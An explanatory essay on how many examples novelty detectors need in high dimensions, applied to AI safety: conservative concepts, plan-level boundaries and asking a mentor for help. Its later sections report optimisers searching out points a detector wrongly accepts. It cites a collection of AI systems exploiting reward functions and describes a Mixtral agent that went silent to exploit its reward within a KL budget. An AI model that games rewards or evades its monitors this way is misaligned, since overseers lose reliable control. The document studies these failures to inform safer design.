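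For Gaussian data, a new point x in d dimensions lies about √d from the centre. The examples' components in the direction of x are one-dimensional Gaussian values, and the largest of n such values is about √(2 log n). If this is less than √d, x lies farther out in its own direction than every example, so no weighted average of the examples can reach it. The convex hull of the examples therefore excludes a typical new point as long as n is below e^(d/2).

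*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the threshold is e^(d/2) examples. As d grows, the share of new points that fall inside the hull goes to zero below this threshold and to one above it. The threshold is about 22,000 examples for d = 20, 7 × 10^10 for d = 50 and 5 × 10^21 for d = 100. For points spread evenly in a ball, it is even higher, roughly d^(d/2).

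*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), the best-known paper on the subject, gets this last case wrong. It presents a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi as a claim about one new point drawn uniformly from a ball, with a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d examples. The original theorem concerns whether any point of the sample lies inside the hull of the others. With that many examples, one of them may well do so by chance, but a single new point still almost certainly falls outside, so the mistake makes the paper's case look weaker than it is.

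Their experiments are sound. They took a standard image classifier, recorded its 512 features for training and test images, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random. The table shows the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
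| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Low intrinsic dimension doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for the hull the way it does for the balls. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through all d dimensions, and the number needed still grew exponentially with d. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data.

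Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the hull should be drawn in the curved coordinates of the data. If the data lie on an arc, a point on the arc between two examples is off the straight line joining them, but it lies between them when position is measured along the arc. To find such coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders on the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of small classifiers. Codes of four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in those codes most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

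This is a good reply to the claim that neural networks always extrapolate, but it is less useful for novelty detection. A code that preserves the classifier's accuracy can drop the differences that reveal a novelty. A hull with few enough dimensions to contain new normal points may also contain gaps in the normal data. The hull of the six sensor readings, for example, runs from 1 to 10 and includes the gap between the machine's two modes. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the training data predicted the classifier's accuracy better than hull membership did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports evidence against this reply, finding that test images still lie well outside the hull in a feature space of 64 dimensions.

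Engineers who optimise over a fitted model face a similar problem, since they want to stay where the model has data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes a hull enlarged by a margin on every side, because the plain hull may be too conservative in high dimensions. The margin reintroduces r. For a million Gaussian examples in a hundred dimensions, a typical new point is about 10 standard deviations from the centre, and the examples reach only about 4.8 in its direction, so the margin must be at least 5 to include that point.

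### What an assumed shape buys

The tightest axis-parallel box records the lowest and highest value of each measurement and accepts whatever lies between them. It needs surprisingly few examples:

1. The box has 2d faces, two for each measurement. At each of the 2d extremes, mark off the slab that holds the outermost share ε/(2d) of normal points.
2. If every slab contains at least one example, the box reaches into every slab. Normal points outside the box then all lie in slabs, so they make up at most a share ε.
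3. A given slab contains none of the n examples with probability at most e^(−nε/(2d)).
4. The probability that any of the 2d slabs is empty is at most 2d · e^(−nε/(2d)). This is at most δ if

n ≥ (2d/ε) · ln(2d/δ)

This bound no longer grows exponentially with the dimension d. With ε = δ = 0.05, it is about 350 examples for d = 2, 5,300 for d = 20 and 33,000 for d = 100.

This result limits only false alarms, and it holds for any normal data. If the normal region is itself a box and the data fill it, the fitted box is also tight, because it never extends beyond the true one. Otherwise, the fitted box can be almost entirely empty. A ball in a hundred dimensions, for example, fills only about one part in 10^70 of the box around it. For the ten sensors that always agree, the fitted box is nearly the whole cube, so it accepts five sensors reading 0.2 alongside five reading 0.8.

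Knowing only that the region is convex is a weaker assumption and helps less. For convex regions with smooth edges, the volume that the convex hull of the examples leaves out shrinks as n^(−2/(d+1)), and *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) credits Korostelev and Tsybakov with showing that no estimator has a faster rate. Halving the missing volume takes about 1,400 times as many examples for d = 20 and 10^15 times as many for d = 100. These factors are roughly the square roots of those the balls need to halve their radius, which is a large saving but still leaves the number of examples impractical.

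*Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal density support* (Brunel, 2013) shows that, for evenly spread data, the error can fall as (ln n)/n in any dimension if the region is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. This rate omits the dependence on the number of corners, and even a cube has 2^100 of them in a hundred dimensions. The box avoids this problem because its designer fixes the directions of the faces in advance, leaving only their 2d positions to estimate.

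### Guarantees for catching anomalies

A small accepted region and a low false-alarm rate don't guarantee that the detector will catch many novelties. If novelties can be anything, they can look exactly like normal points, and *A Radon-Nikodým Perspective on Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that detection is then impossible. Every finite-sample guarantee of detection therefore assumes something about the anomalies.

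Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2016), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point that matches a rare pattern. A pattern is a region chosen beforehand, such as "feature 3 in its lowest tenth and feature 9 in its highest". Let P(h) be the probability that a normal point falls in pattern h, and U(h) the probability under a reference distribution, usually a uniform one. The pattern is rare if

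P(h) / U(h) ≤ τ

for a threshold τ. The detector estimates P(h) by the share of examples in the pattern, and flags a point if any pattern that contains it has an estimated ratio of at most τ + ε/2. It has to flag every point that matches a rare pattern and accept every point whose patterns all have ratios above τ + ε. In between, it may do either.

Siddiqui and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is of order

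(1/ε²) · (log |H| + log(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of patterns. For infinite families of patterns, the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family is, takes the place of log |H|. It is d + 1 for half-spaces, 2d for axis-parallel boxes and at most (d² + 3d)/2 for ellipsoids. None of these is exponential in d, and Siddiqui and colleagues offer this as part of the reason why many detectors work in high dimensions.

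But the order notation omits a factor that appears in the proofs, 1/U_min², where U_min is the reference probability of the smallest pattern. With 20 features of ten ranges each, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, patterns that fix one feature have a U_min of 0.1, and the bound in the proof is about 7,200 examples. The bound rises to 1.1 million for patterns that fix two features and 17 billion for patterns that fix four. A sharper inequality would replace the square by the first power, but the bound would still grow tenfold with every feature that the patterns fix, so rare patterns can be learned from few examples only if they are broad.

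Detecting anomalies may require learning only broad patterns in the data. Siddiqui and colleagues varied the training set from 16 to 32,768 examples on three benchmarks with 9, 10 and 50 features, and performance levelled off at around 1,024 examples regardless of the number of features. It was still weak on the 50-feature data, where the area under the curve settled at about 0.7 or lower. In at least two cases, performance fell steadily as examples were added. They attribute this to a mismatch between the rare patterns and what the benchmark counts as an anomaly.

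Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, make a more general assumption, that anomalies lie where the density of normal data is low relative to a known reference distribution. They draw synthetic anomalies from the reference and train a neural network to separate them from the normal examples. The theorem bounds the reference probability of the region where the network's boundary and the true one disagree, which with a uniform reference is simply its volume. With β for the smoothness of the density and q for how sharply the density crosses the threshold, this volume shrinks as

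n^(−βq / (d + β(q + 2)))

up to logarithms, provided there are at least as many synthetic anomalies as normal examples. The closely related rate for the network's classification error is the best possible. With β = q = 1, halving the volume of disagreement takes 32 times as many examples for d = 2, 8 million times as many for d = 20 and 10^31 times as many for d = 100.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on records of network connections with 119 features. Accuracy levelled off as the number of normal examples rose to 53,875, which they took as support for the theorem. But the theorem applies only if a parameter that sets the neural network's size is greater than e^d, about 5 × 10^51 here. The formula for that parameter divides the number of examples by the fourth power of its logarithm, so this dataset would need more than 10^60 examples to meet the condition. A likelier explanation is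 that most uniform points in 119 dimensions lie far from normal traffic, so even a rough boundary separates them.

A designer with a second sample that contains some unlabelled anomalies can avoid estimating the boundary. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses a clean sample of normal examples and a mixture in which a share α are "aliens", points from unknown classes. Suppose 5% of the clean sample and 13% of the mixture score above some threshold, and α is 10%. If q is the share of aliens above the threshold, then 0.13 = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × q, which gives q = 0.85. The detector therefore catches 85% of aliens, and the calculation uses only one-dimensional scores.

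The difficulty now depends on how rare the aliens are rather than on the dimension, because the calculation divides by α. With 10,000 points in each sample, the estimate of 85% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points when α is 10% and about 32 when it is 1%. The designer also has to know α or an upper bound on it. Too high a value gives a cautious estimate. Assuming 20% in the example would give 45% instead of 85%. In a longer paper, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues work out how to divide a data budget between the two samples and test nine ways to estimate α when no bound is available.

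Labelled anomalies reduce the number of examples needed even further. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) contrasts density estimation, which needs exponentially more examples as dimension grows, with ordinary supervised learning, where the number of labelled examples needed grows only in proportion to the VC dimension of the classifier. For a linear classifier on 122 sensor channels, the VC dimension is 123. The bound applies to future anomalies drawn from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it covers known faults that recur but not new kinds of fault.

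## Could a tight boundary be drawn around world states or plans?

Some AI safety researchers want to draw a tight boundary around things far more complicated than sensor readings, such as a meal, a state of the world or a plan of action. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the explanatory wiki Arbital, defines a conservative concept as a simple one that includes as little as possible beyond things like its known examples.

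Suppose someone learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits these examples, but it also accepts −1 and 9^999, which are quite unlike the numbers known to belong. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" accepts only nine numbers, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" accepts only seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest, but it is a list rather than a simple rule, and it accepts nothing new.

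In the page's main example, a designer shows an AI system five burritos and five other things, then asks it to make a burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may accept a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, because none of the five other things contained any. The designer could add a poisoned burrito as a counterexample, but a rule that excludes botulinum toxin might still accept ricin or radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the designer would not have to list every danger. The five good burritos contain no poison, so a narrow rule around them should exclude poison while still allowing a sixth burrito whose molecules are arranged differently.

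Similarly, a conservative plan resembles plans that people have already approved. A conservative plan for making a burrito involves buying and cooking ingredients instead of building a nanomachine. In a computer game where all the recorded players run along the ground, a conservative plan for moving a box keeps the agent on the ground even if it can fly. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists conservative concepts and conservative planning as open problems.

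In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues used screwdrivers as their example instead. A system sees detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include absurdly tiny ones, which are cheap to produce. The smallest concept contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, and the system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it could make nothing. They want a concept between these two, but admit it is unclear whether conservative concepts are a natural category. As a starting point, they suggest reducing the examples to their important features, generating new objects that match on those features, and adding anomaly detection to catch strange objects that match anyway.

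### How many dimensions does a plan have?

The number of dimensions depends on the description, as it did for photographs. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor imagines files that give the exact arrangement of a burrito's atoms. A 300-gram burrito contains roughly 3 × 10^25 atoms, so such a file would hold about 10^26 coordinates. A comment on the post describes the acceptable burritos as a narrow, twisty target in this space. The vast majority of arrangements that are closer to one example than to any other would be toxic.

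Plain distance is a poor way to tell safe burritos from poisoned ones. Less than a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill, while two safe burritos may differ by 50 grams of beans. A poisoned copy of a safe burrito can therefore be much closer to the original than another safe burrito is.

The dimensions of plans are easier to count. Plans of T steps with d numbers per step have up to T·d dimensions. For example, a delivery robot's plan might be a list of ten moves, each giving a distance east and a distance north. These plans have 20 dimensions if every move can be chosen freely. If every recorded route returns to the depot, the last move follows from the other nine, which leaves 18. If the recorded routes differ only in where the robot turns off the main road and how far it then drives, they have only two dimensions.

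The table uses the earlier bound for a detector that accepts any point within distance r of at least one example, with a 5% false alarm rate. The examples are spread evenly through the normal region, a ball of radius 1 with as many dimensions as the examples have.

| What the detector learns | Dimensions | Examples for r = 0.5, at least | Examples for r = 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ten moves | 20 | 3 million | 3 × 10^20 |
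| Ten moves that return to the depot | 18 | 790,000 | 3 × 10^18 |
| Routes with two free choices | 2 | 12 | 300 |
| Pairs of successive moves | 4 | 48 | 30,000 |

The last row describes a detector that scores each move only together with the one before it. Each recorded route supplies nine such pairs, so 30,000 pairs take only about 3,300 routes. This requires far less data, but the detector doesn't check the plan as a whole. If driving north twice in a row is ordinary, it accepts ten moves north, which could take the robot far outside any area it has ever visited. A similar detector could accept a plan made of small, familiar purchases that add up to something nobody has ever bought.

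The count of T·d also assumes a fixed list of moves. Suppose the robot may find the road open or blocked after each move, and the plan must cover both cases. A ten-move plan then has to specify 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 moves, which takes 2,046 numbers at two per move. People avoid this by planning with a few general rules, such as "if a road is blocked, take the next one", and the dimension then depends on how many adjustable numbers the rules contain.

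### What search does to the error rate

False-alarm rates and rates of missed novelties describe points drawn at random from some source, but an AI system searching for the best plan does not draw at random. Suppose a detector misses one in a million harmful plans drawn from a random generator. A system that tries three million of these plans has a 95% chance of finding at least one that the detector accepts, and the system will choose that plan if the plan also scores well on its objective.

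Taylor and colleagues compare this to spam filtering, where spammers rewrite their messages in response to the filter, so its original accuracy is no longer a good guide to its performance. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why optimisers reach unusual states. If an objective depends on only some of the variables, the best solution will often push the others to extreme values.

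The loose boundaries of the previous section make this worse. With a million examples in a ball of radius 1 in a hundred dimensions, the detector had to accept everything within 1.05 of an example. Along any single direction, a typical normal point lies about 0.1 from the centre, and the farthest of the million examples reaches about 0.45. If the objective increases with distance in that direction, the best accepted point is at about 1.5, well outside the normal region, which ends at 1. Random novelties would seldom land there, but a search that maximises the objective would choose that point.

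When there are many dimensions, even a very accurate detector makes errors close to many inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the detector is wrong about one in a million of them. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all points on the sphere then lie within a certain angle of an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. That angle is about 57 degrees in 20 dimensions and about 5 degrees in 3,072 dimensions. A search that starts from an ordinary input in 3,072 dimensions therefore has to move only a short distance to reach an error.

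*Open-Category Classification* proposes keeping the accepted region small by penalizing the volume that the classifier assigns to known classes, balanced against a penalty on complexity. That volume is hard to measure by sampling random images, because they almost never land in the accepted region. The post suggests compressing the images with an autoencoder and probing the compressed space on a grid, but the number of probes still grows exponentially with the number of compressed dimensions. Ten points per axis in 20 dimensions would require 10^20 probes. Even a small volume gives only limited protection against search, which needs to find just one bad point that the classifier accepts.

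The Arbital page argues that if conservatism is what keeps a powerful optimiser safe, the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes. It suggests treating a plan as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with some special property that the optimiser wants. But the chosen plan is always special in at least one respect, because the system chose it, and the page offers no way around this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems exploited their reward functions or test environments, suggests that loopholes are a practical concern. It finds such exploits in language models, reinforcement learning and artificial evolution, and argues that the common sense of newer models often makes the optimiser better at finding them.

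### The images a classifier accepts

Salvatore and colleagues used search to sample images inside the boundary of an image classifier. For a given class, these are all the images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Each search starts with an image of random noise and changes its pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in that class until it passes 90%.

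They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span, in two ways. One is the two-nearest-neighbour method. The other is the participation ratio, which uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along their D principal components:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

It equals D if the samples vary equally in all directions and 1 if they vary in only one.

| Network | Coordinates | Participation ratio, accepted images | Participation ratio, natural images | Neighbour method, accepted images | Neighbour method, natural images |
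|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, large images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, and an image was accepted if its score was at least 0.6. Natural photographs reach only about 0.3 for a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". Even so, the accepted images looked like noise, and the set of images accepted for a caption of random letters had as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

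They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ in how well they withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The higher it was, the fewer dimensions the accepted images spanned, and the farther a random image had to move to become one of them. For the ordinary classifier, the distance was close to zero. For networks whose accepted sets had the fewest dimensions, the squared distance was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images. Some of the accepted images looked like the right animal only in the most robust networks, and only for classes with unusually few dimensions, such as deer with 80.

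The paper concludes that these networks accept exponentially more images than people would. This is probably true of the ordinary classifier, but the measurements don't establish it, because a set can span many dimensions and still have very little volume. The samples start as noise spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, and they keep nearly all of that spread when an accepted image lies right next to the starting point. A set of thin threads running close to every noise image would therefore give much the same participation ratio. The difference in volume hardly matters for an optimiser, which only needs one accepted image within reach.

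The comparison with people is weaker. Natural photographs are only a small part of what people would accept as a cat, since people also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and through a good deal of noise. If faint noise in every pixel leaves a cat recognisable, then the set of images that people accept has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. The participation ratio is less sensitive to such noise. If the photographs have a ratio of 10, adding independent noise to each pixel, with variance equal to the average pixel variance, raises it only to about 40. A fair test would search for strange images that people accept, as the paper does for networks. The gap would probably shrink but not close, since people don't see a cat in random noise.

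An ordinary classifier is also far from a conservative concept, because it is trained only to tell ten classes apart and is never penalised for accepting noise. A nearest-neighbour detector would reject many of these images easily, as it did the pure noise in the radar experiments. But a detector that uses a neural network's features may have the same weakness, because a search can look for images whose features resemble those of the examples. Taylor and colleagues raised this worry about autoencoders in 2016, and the 18 classifiers suggest that a good defence is still missing.

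### Agents kept close to recorded behaviour

Jessica Taylor's post on positive examples suggests measuring how far a system strays from ordinary burritos. Let b be a learned probability distribution over burritos and f the distribution from which the system actually makes them. Taylor defines the bits of unnaturalness of f as

log₂ of the largest value of f(x) / b(x) over all burritos x

If f(x) never exceeds 2^k · b(x), then the average of any non-negative loss under f is at most 2^k times its average under b. For example, suppose the machine can print only one in a thousand of the burritos that b would produce, and the system samples from those. Then k is about 10 bits, and a disaster with a probability of one in a billion under b has a probability of at most one in a million under f.

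This guarantee holds in any number of dimensions, but it has drawbacks. Any new way of making burritos produces ones that were very unlikely before, so the system may refuse harmless improvements. Stuart Armstrong, in *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon in the whole food chain, including every example burrito. A burrito with the usual amount would then look unnatural, though nothing is wrong with it. Unnaturalness also adds up, so a hundred burritos at 2 bits each make 200 bits for the batch. Taylor worries that a long series could carry a dangerous message even if no single burrito could.

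The guarantee also depends on how accurate b is, and the system has to learn b from examples. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied what happens when b is imperfect. Developers commonly train language models to earn a reward while penalising them for straying from a base model that imitates recorded text. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π/β) over the agent's own behaviour, where π and β are the probabilities that the agent and the base model give to a sequence of actions. The term −log β is a novelty score for behaviour, so the penalty works as a soft boundary around the recorded data.

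Their objection starts from what a careful imitator does in a situation that its data never covered. It can't rule out that the people it imitates would act oddly there, so it gives some probability to odd actions, and more to odd actions that are simple to describe. Suppose an event E has never happened before. The paper proves that once E occurs, the agent can follow a policy with almost the highest possible reward while its divergence from the imitator stays below

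(c + K(U) + K(E) + K(v)) / log 2

where K is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies something, U is the reward, v is a number that depends on the target reward and the history so far, and c is a constant. The amount of training data doesn't appear. More data helps only by using up the simple events, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

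The proof assumes an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real one. They trained an agent based on the open language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it for each cheerful reply from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. The total divergence over the conversation was capped at 10 or 20 nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

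With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early and switched to saying nothing, which kept the student silent too and repeatedly earned the neutral reward. Once the silence had begun, the base model gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations to the agent's in 89% of comparisons at 20 nats and 85% at 10 nats. Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget did not make the silences rarer.

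A budget of 10 nats allows roughly the behaviour that the base model would produce once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The agent therefore stayed close to the model of the data while behaving unlike the data itself. The test was small, and the agent's behaviour was dull rather than dangerous. But density estimation has the same problem. An estimate can be good on average and still be far too high where there are no examples, and here the reward led the agent to such a place.

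### Simple rules and good features

People often learn a concept from very few examples. In *Bayesian concept learning*, lecture slides based on Josh Tenenbaum's research in cognitive science, Murphy gives the case of a child who learns the word "dog" from someone pointing at one. The slides frame the technical problem as fitting a rectangle around positive examples, with no negative examples to show how far it should extend.

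A common answer is to assume that the examples are random members of the concept. Each example of a concept with m members then has probability 1/m, and n examples have probability (1/m)^n. In the number game, the four positive examples are (9/7)⁴, or 2.7, times as probable under "primes between 3 and 19" as under "odd numbers between 3 and 19", and about 2,600 times as probable as under "odd numbers below 100", which has 50 members. Four examples are enough to make the broad rule unlikely, provided that the narrow one was among the candidates and not much more complicated.

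The same reasoning explains why the tightest box in the previous section needed only about 5,300 examples in 20 dimensions, while balls with half the radius of the normal region needed at least three million. This is the strongest reply to the argument from sample counts. Learning the robot's routes doesn't require covering a 20-dimensional space if "stay on public roads and return to the depot" describes them well enough. But the assumption has to be right. Taylor considers uniform samples from a simple set of good burritos and calls the assumption too strong, partly because it favours simple, uniform burritos over realistic ones. Similarly, a box fitted to readings from ten sensors that always agree also accepts readings in which they disagree.

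Good features could also bring the number of dimensions down. Taylor and colleagues sketch how this might work for a state of the world. The goal is a sandwich in a room. A person puts one there while the system observes, and the system records the resulting state G. It then scores any other state S by

−|φ(S) − φ(G)|²

where φ turns a full description of the world into a short list of features. This is a nearest-neighbour score with a single example, so everything depends on φ. In one state the room contains a sandwich. In another, someone has put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The system's sensors show the same thing in both, but they would differ if the camera moved. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, it should separate the two.

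The boundary would still fail for a system that disconnects its camera and feeds itself a simulated room, because the simulation can imitate every future observation. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change only slowly over time. Just before the simulation starts, the system could still have looked and found no sandwich, so the features at that moment are far from those of G, and a slow φ can't jump to G in one step. They call the idea worth exploring but don't test it. For a burrito, the features would need to register a trace of poison that hardly changes anything else, and compression tends to drop such small differences.

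### Referring doubtful steps to a person

A system that can ask the user doesn't have to get every case right. Arbital suggests that a planner could flag non-conservative steps and show them to the user before acting. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes compares this to a human assistant who stops to ask when surprised or torn. Surprise is close to a novelty score, but someone can be torn about a familiar situation. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly calls for developers to detect hard cases and pass them to accountable people. Its warning signs include conflicts between objectives and disagreement among the people affected, which distance from past examples would not reveal.

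The obvious drawback is frequent questions. If the robot's detector flags 5% of ordinary pairs of moves, about 37% of ordinary ten-move plans contain at least one flagged pair. But the answers become new examples, so the questions should become rarer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how quickly. In their model, an agent faces a series of T situations, each a point in n dimensions, and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. A wrong action may cause an irreparable disaster. They assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most a constant L times the distance between them.

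The algorithm does the following in each situation:

1. It picks an action using a standard method that gives more weight to candidate rules which have agreed with the mentor so far.
2. It finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is farther away than a fixed threshold, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

It also occasionally asks at random, to keep learning which rules are good. The check in step 2 is a nearest-neighbour novelty detector with k = 1, applied separately to each action.

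Local generalisation is not enough by itself to keep an agent safe. Suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 short sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each. The wrong action causes disaster with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000 for L = 1. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others. Over a million situations, its chance of avoiding disaster is less than 1 in 50,000, although the mentor would always have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that this happens in general, even in one dimension, when the agent asks in a vanishing share of situations and knows nothing about the mentor's rule.

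If the mentor's rule belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the extra risk of disaster compared with the mentor falls towards zero, and so does the share of situations in which the agent asks. Ignoring logarithms, the paper's bounds on them shrink as

T^(−1/(2n+1)) for the extra risk, and T^(−1/(4n+2)) for the share of questions

Cutting the bound on the share of questions tenfold takes 10^10 times as many situations when n = 2 and 10^82 times as many when n = 20. These are upper limits and a real agent might do far better, but the dimension again appears in the exponent, even with a simple rule and a helpful mentor.

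Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to a setting closer to carrying out a plan, where an agent's actions determine which situations it meets next and it must earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster. The agent's average shortfall in reward per step relative to the mentor still goes to zero, at a rate of about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Both papers are purely theoretical.

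Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that does not use distances. It keeps several models of the person it imitates, all reasonably probable given the data, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns it. In unfamiliar situations the models' predictions differ, so these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among those it keeps, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person. The probability of asking goes to zero over time. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an approximation with a handful of models where mistakes could be catastrophic.

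All of this relies on the person giving good answers. Christiano (2016), an AI safety researcher, argued in an exchange with Yudkowsky that a good enough judge makes a special effort at conservatism unnecessary. If a "burrito" is whatever the judge would call one after careful study, a learner that can pick out definite burritos can get a high reward by making only those, so ordinary training would make it cautious. Using such a judge would also be practical, since it needs to examine only about 1% of the burritos and could put 50 times as much effort into each as the maker does.

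Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a rating machine that the system could never tamper with and that could detect poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano replied that the real question was whether the judge has to be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the maker. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, though he wasn't sure, and said the biggest open problem in the approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. Randomly checking 1% of burritos gives the learner a reason to avoid poison, but it doesn't stop a poisoned burrito among the other 99% from reaching someone's plate, which is what a tight boundary is for.
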